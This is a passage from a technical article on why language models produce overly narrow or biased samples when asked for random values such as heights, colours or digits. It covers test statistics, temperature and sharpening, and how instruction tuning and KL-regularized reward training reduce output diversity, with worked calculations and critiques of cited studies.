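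The KS test is also poor at detecting missing tails. The population without very short or very tall people has a KS statistic of only 0.02, well below any threshold for 1,000 draws, yet it has nobody 195 cm tall to test a clothing-size calculator with. Cumulative curves always start at 0 and end at 1, which leaves little room for a gap at either end. This weakness was already well known when *A Modified Kolmogorov-Smirnov Test Sensitive to Tail Alternatives* (Mason and Schuenemeyer) proposed a version that gives the tails more weight. The SD does better because it squares distances from the mean. This population's SD is 8.8 cm, which would be more than five standard errors too low in a sample of 1,000.

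Rounding can make the KS test reject too often or too rarely, depending on the target. The usual p-values assume continuous data, in which no two values are equal. The manual for SciPy's *ks_2samp*, a common Python function for the test, states this assumption, and R's version prints a warning whenever it finds ties, according to RDocumentation. Heights in whole centimetres contain many ties. If a tester compares them with a continuous target, rounding widens the gap by up to 0.02 and makes a correct model slightly more likely to fail. If the target is also in whole centimetres, the standard p-values tend to be too large, so the test rejects too rarely. *Nested sampling cross-checks using order statistics* (2020) notes that these p-values are conservative for discrete data.

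Neither effect matters when the KS statistic D is 0.51, but they could change the conclusion about a method that nearly restores the spread and brings D down to 0.06. The artificial gap disappears if the reference draws are rounded in the same way as the model's heights. Reshuffling the pooled values between the two samples gives a p-value that remains valid with ties.

Some papers also report the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares the probabilities of individual values and is zero when two distributions are identical. It doesn't account for how far apart the values are, so a misplaced height counts the same whether it is off by one centimetre or thirty. Abaskohi and colleagues conclude that this measure agrees with their KS results, but their table contains a clear exception. On problems stated in words, Nemotron-3-Super passed the KS test about four times as often as GPT-5.4, yet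 its divergence was worse, at 0.48 against 0.30.

### Coat colours and other categories

Colours have no natural order, so they have no cumulative curve, and the measures above do not apply. The usual test relies on the chi-square statistic, already used for the coat colours. With O for a colour's observed count and E for its expected count, it is

χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

Total variation distance (TV) measures the size of the error. With p for the model's share of a colour and q for the target's share, it is

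TV = ½ Σ |p − q|

The factor of one half is there because every coat moved from one colour to another changes two shares.

Suppose that a prompt asks for black, white, red and green coats in equal shares and a model returns 40, 30, 20 and 10 of them in 100 calls. The expected count is 25 for each, so

χ² = (15² + 5² + 5² + 15²) / 25 = 20

TV = ½ (0.15 + 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.15) = 0.20

For the 100 coats, χ² is 20, which is above the 1% threshold of 11.3 for four categories, so the model fails the test. The TV of 0.20 means that 20 of the 100 coats would have to change colour to match the target. If the proportions stayed the same, χ² would rise to 200 with 1,000 coats and fall to 4 with 20 coats, where the model would pass. TV would be 0.20 in both cases.

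With the seven coat colours in Zhao and colleagues' experiment, a model fails the χ² test at the 1% level if its value is above 16.8. All five models failed when they chose colour alone, with values from 437.5 to 5779.6. TV is easier to interpret. Calculated from the published shares, it is 0.29 for DeepSeek, 0.40 for Qwen3, 0.56 for GPT-OSS, 0.71 for Llama-4 and 0.84 for Llama-3.3. The maximum is 0.86, for a model that makes every coat the same colour. A model that sampled correctly would still have a TV of about 0.03 over 1,000 coats and about 0.10 over 100 coats by chance, so small samples make a good model look worse than it is.

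TV does not show whether the surplus went to one colour or several. For example, a model that used only four of the seven colours, in equal shares, would have a TV of 0.43, close to Qwen3's 0.40. But its most frequent colour would appear on 25% of the coats, compared with 54% for Qwen3. The share of the most frequent colour is therefore worth reporting too.

### Which measures to report together

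For a numerical attribute, the mean shows whether the outputs are off-centre, the SD ratio shows whether they are too narrow, and the KS statistic or W₁ shows how far the whole distribution is from the target. The share of the most frequent value helps to detect heaping, and the shares of people more than two SDs above and below the mean show whether the tails are missing. For a categorical attribute, the main measures are TV, which shows how far the distribution is from the target, and the share of the most frequent category, which shows whether the outputs are concentrated in one category. A chi-square test checks whether chance could explain the difference from the target. For both kinds of attribute, readers also need to know the number of draws, how values were rounded and whether each value came from a separate call.

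Zhao and colleagues report the mean, the SD and the KS statistic for heights, which are enough to show that the spread collapsed. They don't report the share of answers at each model's most frequent height, so readers can't check directly whether heaping explains the rest of GPT-4o's KS statistic of 0.51.

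## How token probabilities decide which numbers appear and how widely they vary

A model's tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, determines how many random draws the model needs to produce one height. GPT-4o's tokenizer has a single token for 172, so the model produces the height in one draw. Qwen3's tokenizer splits numbers into digits, so the model draws a 1, then a 7, then a 2.

### One height, digit by digit

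To match the height target, a model that writes digit by digit must get several distributions right. In 99.9% of replies, the first digit should be 1. The table shows what should follow for the four most common second digits, with heights in whole centimetres.

| Second digit | Heights | Correct probability | Chance that the third digit is 0 | Chance that the third digit is 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
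| 5 | 150–159 cm | 14.6% | 4.5% | 16.6% |
| 6 | 160–169 cm | 34.9% | 7.6% | 11.4% |
| 7 | 170–179 cm | 33.3% | 11.9% | 7.3% |
| 8 | 180–189 cm | 12.7% | 17.2% | 4.3% |

After "17", the third digit should be 2 in 11.4% of replies. The probability of 172 is therefore 0.999 × 0.333 × 0.114 = 0.038. The correct probabilities for the third digit depend on the second digit. 9 is the most likely third digit after "15" or "16" and the least likely after "17" or "18".

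Errors at the second digit reduce the spread most. If the model always generated 7 as the second digit, every height would fall between 170 and 179 cm, and the SD would be 2.8 cm even if the third digits were distributed correctly. Errors at the third digit mostly cause heaping, which can leave the SD ratio close to 1.

### Reading the whole distribution from the logits

A researcher with access to the logits can calculate the probability of every height without making a thousand calls. Requeima, Bronskill and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Processes*, describe how to do this for any number, building on a similar method in LLMTime, an earlier forecasting system. They give the model the beginning of a number, read the probability of each possible next digit, and multiply the probabilities from each step. For example, the probability of a value from 1.0 up to 1.1 is the probability of "1", times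 that of a decimal point after "1", times that of "0" after "1.". Dividing this by the width of the interval, 0.1, gives the probability density there. Each further digit makes the intervals ten times narrower.

A model that generates numbers digit by digit needs only eight computations to find the probability of every whole-centimetre height from 140 to 199 cm: one after the prompt, one after "1", and one after each of "14" to "19". A model with a single token for each height needs only one.

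The calculation also has to account for where a number ends, because "17" could be a complete answer or the start of 172, and "172" could be the start of 172.5. Requeima and colleagues place an end marker after every number in the prompt, so that the model writes one too, and they include the marker's probability in the product. The calculated distributions closely matched the models' samples, although in principle the probability of "12" plus the marker could differ from the probability that the model gives to the whole range from 12 to 13.

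Their experiments also show that writing numbers as tokens does not by itself make the distribution narrow. When they gave Llama-3-70B example points from a process with two peaks, its predictions also had two peaks. These tests used mostly base models and gave them data points to continue rather than a stated target.

Commercial services provide fewer token probabilities, and Jang and colleagues could read only those of the 20 most likely tokens from GPT-4o. These are enough to detect a collapsed distribution, but if a model followed the height target correctly, the 20 most likely heights would hold only 68% of the probability. For models that reason before answering, Gu and colleagues switched the reasoning off before reading the logits, because the model may settle on a number while reasoning, and the logits of the final answer would then show only that it is copying that number.

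### Neighbouring heights are separate labels

Softmax calculates token probabilities from the logits alone, so it does not account for 171 being close to 172 and far from 140. The usual training objective does not account for these distances either. Its penalty is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If that token is 172 and the model gave it a probability of 0.1, the penalty is 2.3, whether the remaining probability was on 171 or on 140.

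Models can still learn that neighbouring numbers are similar, because such numbers occur in similar sentences. But they also learn that people write some numbers more often than others, and the formula doesn't smooth out these differences. A model can therefore give 170 a high probability and 171 almost none.

A developer could add a penalty that grows with the distance between the predicted number and the correct one, so that 171 would count as a smaller error than 140. This would make the model account for the order of numbers, but it could also reduce the spread. Suppose the training texts contain heights of 159, 169 and 179 cm equally often. A model that always predicts 169 cm is off by 6.7 cm on average. A model that predicts all three heights in the correct proportions is off by 8.9 cm, because its random choice often differs from the height in the text. A penalty on distance alone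 would therefore favour the model with no variation. The usual penalty is lowest on average when the predicted proportions are correct, so it does not favour reduced variation.

### How sharpening narrows a bell curve

Sharpening raises every probability to a power γ (gamma) above 1 and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Lowering the temperature has exactly this effect. Since exp(uᵢ / T) is the same as exp(uᵢ) raised to the power 1/T, a temperature of T raises each probability to the power

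γ = 1 / T

A normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ has a curve proportional to

exp(−(x − μ)² / 2σ²)

Raising it to the power γ multiplies the exponent by γ:

exp(−γ(x − μ)² / 2σ²)

This is the curve of another normal distribution, with the same mean and an SD of σ / √γ, or σ√T in terms of temperature. Quadrupling the temperature doubles the SD, and lowering it from 1 to 0.25 halves the SD.

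If a model's heights followed a normal curve with an SD of s cm at a temperature of 1, widening the SD to the target of 10 cm would require a temperature of (10 / s)². The table applies this formula to the SDs that Zhao and colleagues measured at that temperature in the joint test.

| Model | SD at T = 1 | Predicted SD at T = 2 | Temperature needed for 10 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.6 cm | 7.9 cm | 3.2 |
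| Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-120B | 3.9 cm | 5.5 cm | 6.6 |
| GPT-4o | 3.0 cm | 4.2 cm | 11 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 1.5 cm | 2.1 cm | 44 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.9 cm | 1.3 cm | 123 |

OpenAI's interface allows temperatures up to 2, which would widen GPT-4o's spread from 3 cm by less than a fifth of the amount needed to reach 10 cm. Even a temperature of 11 would still leave its mean 3.7 cm too high, because changing the temperature of a normal distribution does not change its mean.

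Sharpening affects other distributions differently. An exponential distribution, which often describes waiting times, has a mean equal to its SD, and sharpening divides both by γ. An even distribution over seven colours does not change, because equal probabilities remain equal when raised to the same power. Sharpening can only enlarge a preference that already exists, but it can make a slight one dominant. If a model gives green a probability of 20% and each of the six other colours 13.3%, sharpening with γ = 10 raises green to 91%.

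### Why digits complicate the calculation

The √T rule is exact only if the model chooses the whole number in one draw. If it writes the number digit by digit, temperature changes each digit's probabilities separately, which is not the same as changing the probabilities of complete heights.

Suppose a model returns 168 cm with probability 0.25, 169 cm with probability 0.25 and 170 cm with probability 0.5. If each height is one token, a very high temperature makes all three equally likely. If each digit is a separate token, the second digit is equally likely to be 6 or 7. After "16" the model chooses evenly between 8 and 9, and after "17" it always writes 0. Every choice is either even or certain, so changing the temperature has no effect on the probabilities of these heights.

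The rule is a fair guide for smooth distributions but a poor one for distributions with heaping. For normally distributed heights with a mean of 169 cm and an SD of 3 cm, applying a temperature of 11.1 to each digit gives an SD of about 11 cm, compared with 10 cm when each height is a single token.

Temperature also affects the tokens that aren't heights. Suppose a model has 200,000 tokens, with one token per height, and its heights have an SD of 3 cm. Suppose also that each token that isn't a height has a probability of one in a trillion. At T = 1, one of these other tokens would appear about once in five million calls. At T = 2, one would appear in 5% of calls, and at T = 11, the temperature needed to restore the spread, in 99.9% of them.

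### Tests of temperature and top-p

Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, while top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens. Both only remove options, so neither can add variety that the full distribution lacks.

Recommended sampling settings can remove much of the variation in a model's output, even when its probabilities are perfect. Gu and colleagues followed the recommended settings for Qwen3, which are a temperature of 0.6, a top-p of 0.95 and a top-k of 20. If a model that writes heights digit by digit had perfect probabilities for the height target, applying these settings to each digit, temperature first, would reduce the SD from 10 cm to about 7.3 cm and limit heights to between 151 and 188 cm.

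Zhao and colleagues avoided this loss in their main tests, but they also varied temperature and top-p for GPT-4o and Google's Gemma-3-27B on all 15 distributions in their benchmark. The table shows the Wasserstein-1 distances for 1,000 independent requests for a number from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and an SD of 1. The last column is not in the paper. It is calculated from GPT-4o's distance at T = 1 using the √T rule, on the assumption that lost spread is the only error.

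| Temperature | GPT-4o | Gemma-3 | √T prediction for GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.81 | 0.42 |
| 1.0 | 0.27 | 0.72 | (starting point) |
| 1.2 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.22 |

GPT-4o followed the prediction closely, but Gemma-3 hardly responded to temperature. At the two lower temperatures, Gemma-3 did no better than a model that returned 0 every time, which would have a distance of 0.80.

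Across the full benchmark, lowering GPT-4o's temperature from 1 to 0.2 increased the distance for all 15 distributions. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.2 reduced the distance for six distributions, increased it for seven and left it unchanged for two. Only one distribution passed its statistical test at 1.2, and none passed at the lower temperatures. Top-p made less difference to the normal distribution, where lowering it from 1 to 0.9 increased GPT-4o's distance from 0.27 to 0.31.

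Even a temperature of 1.2 damaged some of GPT-4o's output when it wrote a thousand numbers in a single reply. For three distributions, Zhao and colleagues tried five times and got garbled text that their program could not read. For the normal distribution, the Wasserstein-1 distance rose from 0.10 to 1.9, yet the numbers still passed the KS test. A few enormous values would explain both results. One value of 1,800 among a thousand adds 1.8 to the distance but moves the cumulative curve by only a tenth of a percentage point.

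Gu and colleagues tested a wider range of settings, changing one at a time. They varied temperature from 0 to 2, top-p from 0.1 to 1, and top-k from 10 to no limit. For uniform distributions, the p-values stayed close to zero at every setting. For the normal distribution, the highest p-value was 7 × 10⁻⁸, at a temperature of 1.8.

The paper concludes that changing these settings cannot fix the failure. That is correct if fixing it means passing the test, but there is a large improvement that is hard to see from the p-values. If the test was one-sample, the best result for the normal distribution corresponds to a KS statistic of about 0.09, compared with about 0.37 for Qwen3-8B at the recommended settings. The two figures may come from different models, since the paper plots its temperature results for Qwen3-14B, but Gu and colleagues also observe that the samples came closer to the target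 at high temperatures. Lost spread alone would produce a KS statistic of 0.09 at an SD ratio of 0.7.

Because of this improvement, they tried temperatures of 2.5, 3, 4, 5 and 10. The samples still failed the test, and new errors appeared. The models often did not put the number in the box that the prompt required, and they returned extreme numbers more often.

Such failures are likely in any long reply, because the temperature applies to the whole text, not just to the number. If each of 100 tokens has a 1% chance of ruining the reply, 63% of replies will fail.

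### Gaps that no available temperature can close

Jang and colleagues measured the gap between GPT-4o's two most likely tokens as the difference between the natural logarithms of their probabilities. This equals the difference between the tokens' logits, because the softmax denominator cancels out. A gap of g nats means that the first token is e^g times as likely as the second.

Across the target distributions, the logit gap between the top two options ranged from 3.75 to more than 16 nats. At 3.75 nats the leading option is about 43 times as likely as the next, and at 14 nats it is about 1.2 million times as likely. A 70/30 split requires a gap of only ln(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.85 nats. Dividing all logits by the temperature divides the gap too, so reducing a 14-nat gap to 0.85 would require a temperature of about 16.5, and even the smallest gap would require 4.4. At the maximum permitted temperature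 of 2, a 14-nat gap still leaves one option about 1,100 times as likely as the other.

No single temperature would suit every request either. With the same 14-nat gap, reaching a target of 90% and 10% would require a temperature of about 6.4, because the correct gap for that target is larger.

GPT-4o's answers did depend on the instructions. When Jang and colleagues swapped the two percentages, the only answer it gave changed from A to B. When they asked for the first and last of five options 50% of the time each, it correctly avoided the middle three but returned the first every time. Sharpening leaves equal probabilities equal, so the model must have assigned the two options different probabilities before any sharpening.

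### Which numbers attract the probability

Random-number requests show a model's bias towards certain answers most clearly, because every answer should be equally likely. GPT-4o returns 42 and 7 too often, which is part of a broader pattern that Jang and colleagues found over 200 calls per request.

| Request | GPT-4o's answers | Correct value |
|---|---|---|
| Whole number from 1 to 100 | 42 in 78% of calls | 1% |
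| Whole number from 1 to 10 | 7 in 97% of calls | 10% |
| Letter of the alphabet | G in 47% of calls | 3.8% |
| Coin flip | Heads in 85% of calls | 50% |
| Decimal number from 0 to 1 | Near 0.55, with an SD of 0.11 | SD of 0.29 |

Telling a model not to pick its most frequent number does not restore variety. When told not to pick 42, GPT-4o chose 37 in 52% of calls. Five models from other families each had a different most frequent number between 1 and 100: 73, 47, 53, 42 and 1. When Gu and colleagues switched off Qwen3's reasoning, it returned only 42 for this range.

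Gu and colleagues suggest that 7 and 42 are favourites because they are common in the training data. Frequency alone is unlikely to explain all the choices, since 10 and 100 are also very common. None of the favourites between 1 and 100 is a multiple of five, which suggests that the models have learned which numbers look random to people. When asked for a person's height, models may favour different numbers, such as 170 or 175, because people often round heights.

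Gu and colleagues found that Qwen3-14B's draws from a normal distribution clustered half an SD on either side of the mean, at temperatures of both 0.6 and 2. Digit-by-digit writing may also explain this pattern. With a mean of 0 and an SD of 1, about two thirds of correct draws lie between −1 and 1 and therefore begin with "0." or "−0.". The next digit should be nearly uniform, with probabilities falling from 11.7% for 0 to 7.4% for 9. If the model favours middle digits such as 5 and 7, as it does when asked for a random digit, its draws will cluster around 0.5 and −0.5. Measuring the probability the model gives to each digit could test this conjecture.

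### Do samples drift towards an ideal?

Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues argue in *A Theory of LLM Sampling* (2024) that a model's answers, including numbers, depend partly on what is statistically common and partly on what the model represents as ideal, so samples drift from the average towards the ideal. They later published the work at ACL as *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* (2025).

Their main experiment uses an invented hobby called "glubbing", so a model can't have learned anything about it. In the April 2025 revision, the prompt lists the hours that 100 people spend on it, drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 45 and an SD of 15. Each number has a grade from A+ to D−. In one version higher numbers get better grades, in another lower numbers do, and in a control version numbers near the mean get the best grades. The prompt ends with a request for a sample number of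 hours. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, answered 100 times per version and estimated the average in separate calls.

| Version | Mean of the samples | Model's estimate of the average |
|---|---|---|
| More hours are better | 46.7 | 44.9 |
| Fewer hours are better | 36.5 | 45.0 |
| Hours near the mean are best | 45.0 | 45.0 |

The estimates of the average were accurate, so the shift did not come from misreading the data. It also appeared with other invented words and other wordings of the request, and it persisted when the prompt included a warning against values that were too high or too low. When the team changed the mean of the listed hours from 45 to values as high as 545, the samples always shifted in the predicted direction, by 1 to 44 hours.

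The downward shift in the table (8.5 hours) is much larger than the upward shift (1.8 hours), possibly because the prompts differ in more than their grades. The prompt that favours more hours includes a statement that doctors recommend glubbing, while the one that favours fewer includes a warning about serious health risks. The experiment is good evidence that a model's numbers shift towards what the prompt recommends, but it does not isolate the effect of the grades.

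This kind of drift moves the centre of a distribution without necessarily narrowing it. Sivaprasad and colleagues describe an earlier study of people in which the best-fitting model multiplied the probability of each number by the exponential of its value. If value rises steadily with the number, at a rate k, this multiplies a normal curve by exp(kx), which gives a normal curve with the same SD and a mean of μ + kσ². An ideal of tallness could therefore help explain why the average heights in the coat experiment were too high, though nobody has tested this. It could not explain why their SDs were too small.

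The glubbing samples also lost spread. In five variations that described the hobby's effects on fitness, sleep and other things, their SDs ranged from 6.0 to 12.2 hours, giving SD ratios of 0.40 to 0.81. Two of the five variations have identical means and SDs but different p-values, which looks like a copying error, so these figures need some caution.

In the control version, the samples did not differ significantly from the input (p = 0.52) on a Mann–Whitney U test. This test checks whether the values in one group tend to be higher than those in the other, so a model that answered 45 every time would pass it easily. The result therefore cannot support Sivaprasad and colleagues' conclusion that the model can reproduce the input distribution.

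The second part of the paper covers 500 real quantities, such as daily hours of television. In separate calls, GPT-4 gave the average, the ideal and a sample for each. After exclusions, 444 quantities remained. The sample was on the ideal side of the average for 304 of them (68%), compared with the 50% the authors expected by chance. *A Theory of LLM Sampling* (2025), a summary page from the same team, says that samples lean "overwhelmingly" towards the ideal, which is too strong a word for 68%.

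Chance is also a doubtful standard for these quantities. Many have a long upper tail, where a few people with very high values pull the average above the most common value. Sharpening such a distribution moves the samples down towards the most common value. For habits that people consider bad, the ideal is also below the average, so sharpening and a drift towards the ideal would both lower the samples. The glubbing experiment avoids this problem because its distribution is symmetrical and its ideal can lie on either side of the average.

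A more serious problem affects a smaller set of quantities, which the authors took from the earlier study of people. Many of GPT-4's samples for these quantities are close to 3 whatever the question, and the April 2025 revision still includes these values. GPT-4 put the average number of calories eaten in a day at 2,400 and the ideal at 2,000, but its sample was 3.7. For hours of sleep a night, it gave an average of 7.4, an ideal of 7.7 and a sample of 3.2. Of the 36 samples in this comparison, 25 lie between 2 and 4. When the authors repeated the test at a temperature of 0, all 40 samples fell in that range.

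The prompts for these samples were bare phrases in capital letters, such as "number of calories for a person to consume in a day", and the model may have returned a small number regardless of the quantity. Such answers can still appear to support the theory. In the repeated test, 33 of the 40 quantities have an ideal that differs from the average. A model that always answered 3 would fall on the ideal side of the average for 24 of those 33, or 73%, which is more than the 68% in the main test.

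These samples also undermine the paper's comparison with people. Sivaprasad and colleagues report a correlation of −0.02 between the drift in GPT-4's answers and the drift in human answers, and conclude that the model's ideals differ from human ones. But most of GPT-4's answers in that comparison had little to do with the question, so we would expect a correlation near zero whatever its ideals are. The main test may not have this problem, because it worded its requests as full questions, but its 68% is evidence only if the sampled values are of a plausible size.

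## How training narrows the outputs

Instruction-tuned models usually give less varied answers than the base models they come from, and experiments that directly alter a model's weights show that tuning is at least part of the cause. The comparisons below used digits, coin flips and choices among a few options, so applying them to attributes such as height is an inference.

### Base and tuned versions of the same model

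Jang and colleagues compared the base and tuned versions of three small open models. They made 200 separate calls for each of five target distributions: five options with equal shares, a fair coin, a 70/30 split, and two uneven distributions over five options (40/10/0/10/40 and 50/20/10/10/10). The table gives the total variation distance (TV) from the target, averaged over the five targets.

| Model | Base | Tuned | Base, second run | Tuned, second run |
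|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.22 | 0.54 |

A model that always returned the most likely option would average 0.54 on these five targets. The tuned Qwen2.5 has the same average and the same score as such a model on each target, so it has lost practically all variation.

The base models also missed their targets. Over 200 calls, a correct sampler would miss by about 0.04 on average because of chance. A model that ignored the percentages and chose evenly among the options would miss by about 0.20, and the base models' average was about the same. Mistral's base version came within 0.03 of the 70/30 split, so it was not simply choosing evenly. On average, though, the base models' answers were varied but inaccurate, so tuning did not take away a demonstrated ability to follow stated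 percentages.

Tuning helped in one case, where Llama's distance from the 70/30 target fell from 0.15 to 0.02. Sharpening could have done this if the base model's choices were too even. For example, raising the probabilities in a 55/45 split to about the fourth power and rescaling them gives 70/30.

Gu and colleagues read the probabilities of digits from the logits. Digits are more like heights because they have a spread. Digits drawn evenly from 0 to 9 have an SD of 2.87. The published probabilities for OLMo3-7B give an SD of 2.63 for the base version (an SD ratio of 0.91) and 1.55 for the reasoning version (a ratio of 0.54). In Qwen3-8B, no digit had more than 14% of the probability before tuning, but two digits shared 97% of it afterwards, and the distance from an even distribution rose from 0.12 to 0.77. Both tuned models answered without their usual reasoning.

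### Testing whether tuning is the cause

Jang and colleagues' three comparisons changed both the model and the prompt. Base models do not reliably follow an instruction given without examples, so the researchers gave each one three example questions with answers before the real question. They gave the tuned models only the real question, in the models' usual chat format.

A second experiment removed this difference. Tuning changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. The tuning update is the tuned weights minus the base weights. Jang and colleagues added different multiples of this update to the base weights and used the same prompt throughout. A multiple of 0 gives the base model, 1 gives the tuned model, and 1.25 goes beyond any model the developers released.

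| Multiple of the update | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2: mean TV | 0.236 | 0.234 | 0.254 | 0.274 | 0.317 | 0.410 |
| OLMo-2: probability of the top answer | 0.395 | 0.404 | 0.431 | 0.456 | 0.477 | 0.550 |
| Qwen2.5: mean TV | 0.198 | 0.248 | 0.291 | 0.379 | 0.459 | 0.519 |
| Qwen2.5: probability of the top answer | 0.588 | 0.609 | 0.635 | 0.702 | 0.849 | 0.947 |

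This is evidence that the change in weights increased the error, because nothing else changed and the error grew with the size of the change. The full update raised Qwen2.5's distance by 0.26. The original comparison found a gap of 0.34, so the different prompts may explain about a quarter of it.

The evidence of narrowing is stronger for Qwen2.5 than for OLMo-2. A model that matched all five targets would give its top answer an average probability of 0.46. Qwen2.5's average rose from 0.588 to 0.849, much further above that value. OLMo-2's rose from 0.395 to 0.477, which is close to 0.46, even though its distance from the targets increased. Much of OLMo-2's additional error at this stage may come from favouring the wrong options, although an average can hide errors in opposite directions.

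Further training does not always narrow the outputs. Qwen2.5-Coder started from the same base model and was trained on trillions more tokens that were not instructions. Its mean distance was 0.168, slightly better than the base model's 0.203, while the instruction-tuned version's was 0.540. This is only one control from one model family, but it makes the length of training an unlikely explanation.

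A researcher could run the same test on heights by giving the height prompt to a base model with increasing multiples of its tuning update added, and measuring the SD at each step. A steady fall in the SD would show that tuning causes variance collapse in heights as well.

### Where in training the variety is lost

The usual stages of tuning are supervised fine-tuning on example responses, direct preference optimization (DPO) on pairs of better and worse responses, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on problems whose answers a program can check.

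The developers of OLMo-2 released a version of the model after each training stage, and Jang and colleagues tested every version on the same five targets.

| Version of OLMo-2 | Mean TV | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.236 | – |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.321 | 0.085 |
| After DPO | 0.411 | 0.090 |
| After RLVR | 0.442 | 0.031 |

The distance grew at every stage, and a second run gave the same order. The last increase is not much larger than the chance variation expected from 200 calls per target. Each stage starts from the result of the previous one, so the figures show when the error grew but not what each method would do by itself. Verifiable rewards might have had a larger effect on a model that had not been through the other two stages.

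*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a model's continuations of the same poem differed in meaning, on a scale where 100% is the maximum. It tested Tulu-3, a family of models tuned from Llama-3.1-70B. The base model scored 45.4%, the version after supervised fine-tuning 20.8%, and the version after DPO 10.8%. About 70% of the loss occurred during supervised fine-tuning, before the model was trained on any preference pairs.

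The training stage that most reduces diversity varies between models. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) cites earlier work in which some models lost most of their diversity during supervised fine-tuning and others during DPO. The effect of training also depends on the task. In another study the paper cites, reinforcement learning from human feedback made summaries less diverse but did not meaningfully change diversity in instruction following.

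### The optimum of reward training

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first train a reward model, which scores replies, on people's preferences. They then train the language model to earn high scores while staying close to a reference model, usually an earlier version of itself. The KL divergence measures how far the model has moved. For each possible reply y, let π₀(y) be its probability under the reference model and π(y) its probability under the model in training. The KL divergence is

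KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) ln(π(y) / π₀(y))

It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With r(y) for the reward and β for the strength of the penalty, training tries to maximise

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β KL(π‖π₀)

The best possible π follows from a short rearrangement. Since r(y) equals β ln exp(r(y)/β), the reward can go inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) ln[π(y) / (π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β))]

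Now define a new distribution by dividing π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) by its sum over all replies, Z:

π\*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The objective becomes −β KL(π‖π\*) + β ln Z, where π\* is the reference distribution with each probability multiplied by exp(r(y)/β) and the results rescaled to sum to 1. Training cannot change the second term, and the first reaches its maximum of zero when π equals π\*, so π\* is the optimum. DPO aims for the same kind of optimum without training a separate reward model.

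Dividing the probabilities of two replies removes Z:

π\*(y₁) / π\*(y₂) = [π₀(y₁) / π₀(y₂)] × exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂)) / β)

If two heights earn the same reward, training leaves the ratio between their probabilities as it was in the reference model. If one earns slightly more, the ratio shifts in its favour by an amount that depends on β, the strength of the KL penalty. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) describes 0.001 as a commonly used value. At that value, a height that earns only 0.01 more reward becomes about 22,000 times as likely, relative to the other, as it was in the reference model.

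### A preference for typical text

Zhang and colleagues propose that human preferences are one source of sharpening. Psychological research suggests that people like text that is familiar and easy to process. If annotators favour such text, the reward model learns to favour it too. Zhang and colleagues describe this with a reward that has two main parts:

r(y) = u(y) + α ln π₀(y)

Here u(y) is the true quality of the reply, and α is the weight that annotators give to typicality. The reference model's log-probability serves as the measure of typicality, because it is high for the kind of text that the model met often in training. Substituting this reward into the optimum gives

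π\*(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + α/β) exp(u(y)/β)

Suppose all plausible heights are equally good answers, so u(y) is the same for each. The last factor then cancels, and training sharpens the distribution with the exponent γ = 1 + α/β. Any positive α narrows it, and a weaker KL penalty narrows it further.

Since sharpening divides the SD of a normal distribution by √γ, shrinking it from 10 cm to 3 cm requires

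γ = (10/3)² = 11.1, so α/β = 10.1

This assumes the reference model's heights had an SD of 10 cm. If the SD were only 6 cm, α/β would need to be 3.

Zhang and colleagues estimated α from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and tested whether the response with the higher average log-probability per token under a base model tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. Moving from one standard deviation below the average difference in log-probability to one above it raised the chance of the higher rating by 17 to 19 percentage points.

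With α = 0.57, a ratio of 10.1 requires a β of about 0.056 if the reply is a single token. Longer replies require a smaller β, because the estimate of α uses the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the total for the whole reply. In a description of 100 tokens, changing only the height token affects the average by a hundredth as much, so β would have to be about 0.0006. That is not far from the common value of 0.001, at which the SD would fall to 3.9 cm. Typicality bias could therefore be strong enough to produce the collapse, but β depends on the scale of the rewards, and developers rarely train until the model reaches the optimum.

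Some of the estimated α may reflect annotators' preference for good writing rather than for typical text. Two responses can be equally correct while one is clumsier, and clumsy text is both less probable and less helpful. Zhang and colleagues also examined four other preference datasets with five base models. The preferred response was the more probable one in 54% to 62% of pairs, but they did not match the responses for correctness. GPT-4 supplied the preferences in one of the four datasets, and another mixed several methods, so not all the results reflect human preferences.

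Sharpening the base model's distribution cannot alone explain the digit probabilities either, because sharpening never changes which answers are more likely than others. In the base version of OLMo3-7B, 4 was the most likely digit, at 13.6%, followed by 3 at 13.2%. In the reasoning version, 3 had 69.4% and 4 had 4.4%. Sharpening could still have happened late in training, after supervised fine-tuning had changed the order.

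So far, the evidence that typicality bias narrows outputs is indirect. In preference data, raters tend to favour more typical answers, and a derivation shows that training on such preferences would narrow a model's outputs. A direct test would tune two copies of a model, one on ordinary preference pairs and one on pairs whose two answers are equally typical, and compare how much each copy's answers vary.

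### Small differences in reward

A reward can narrow heights without favouring typical text in general. Suppose that the reward model slightly prefers people of about 173 cm and lowers the reward by c(x − 173)² for a height of x cm. If the reference heights are normal with an SD of σ, the optimum is also normal, and its SD s satisfies

1/s² = 1/σ² + 2c/β

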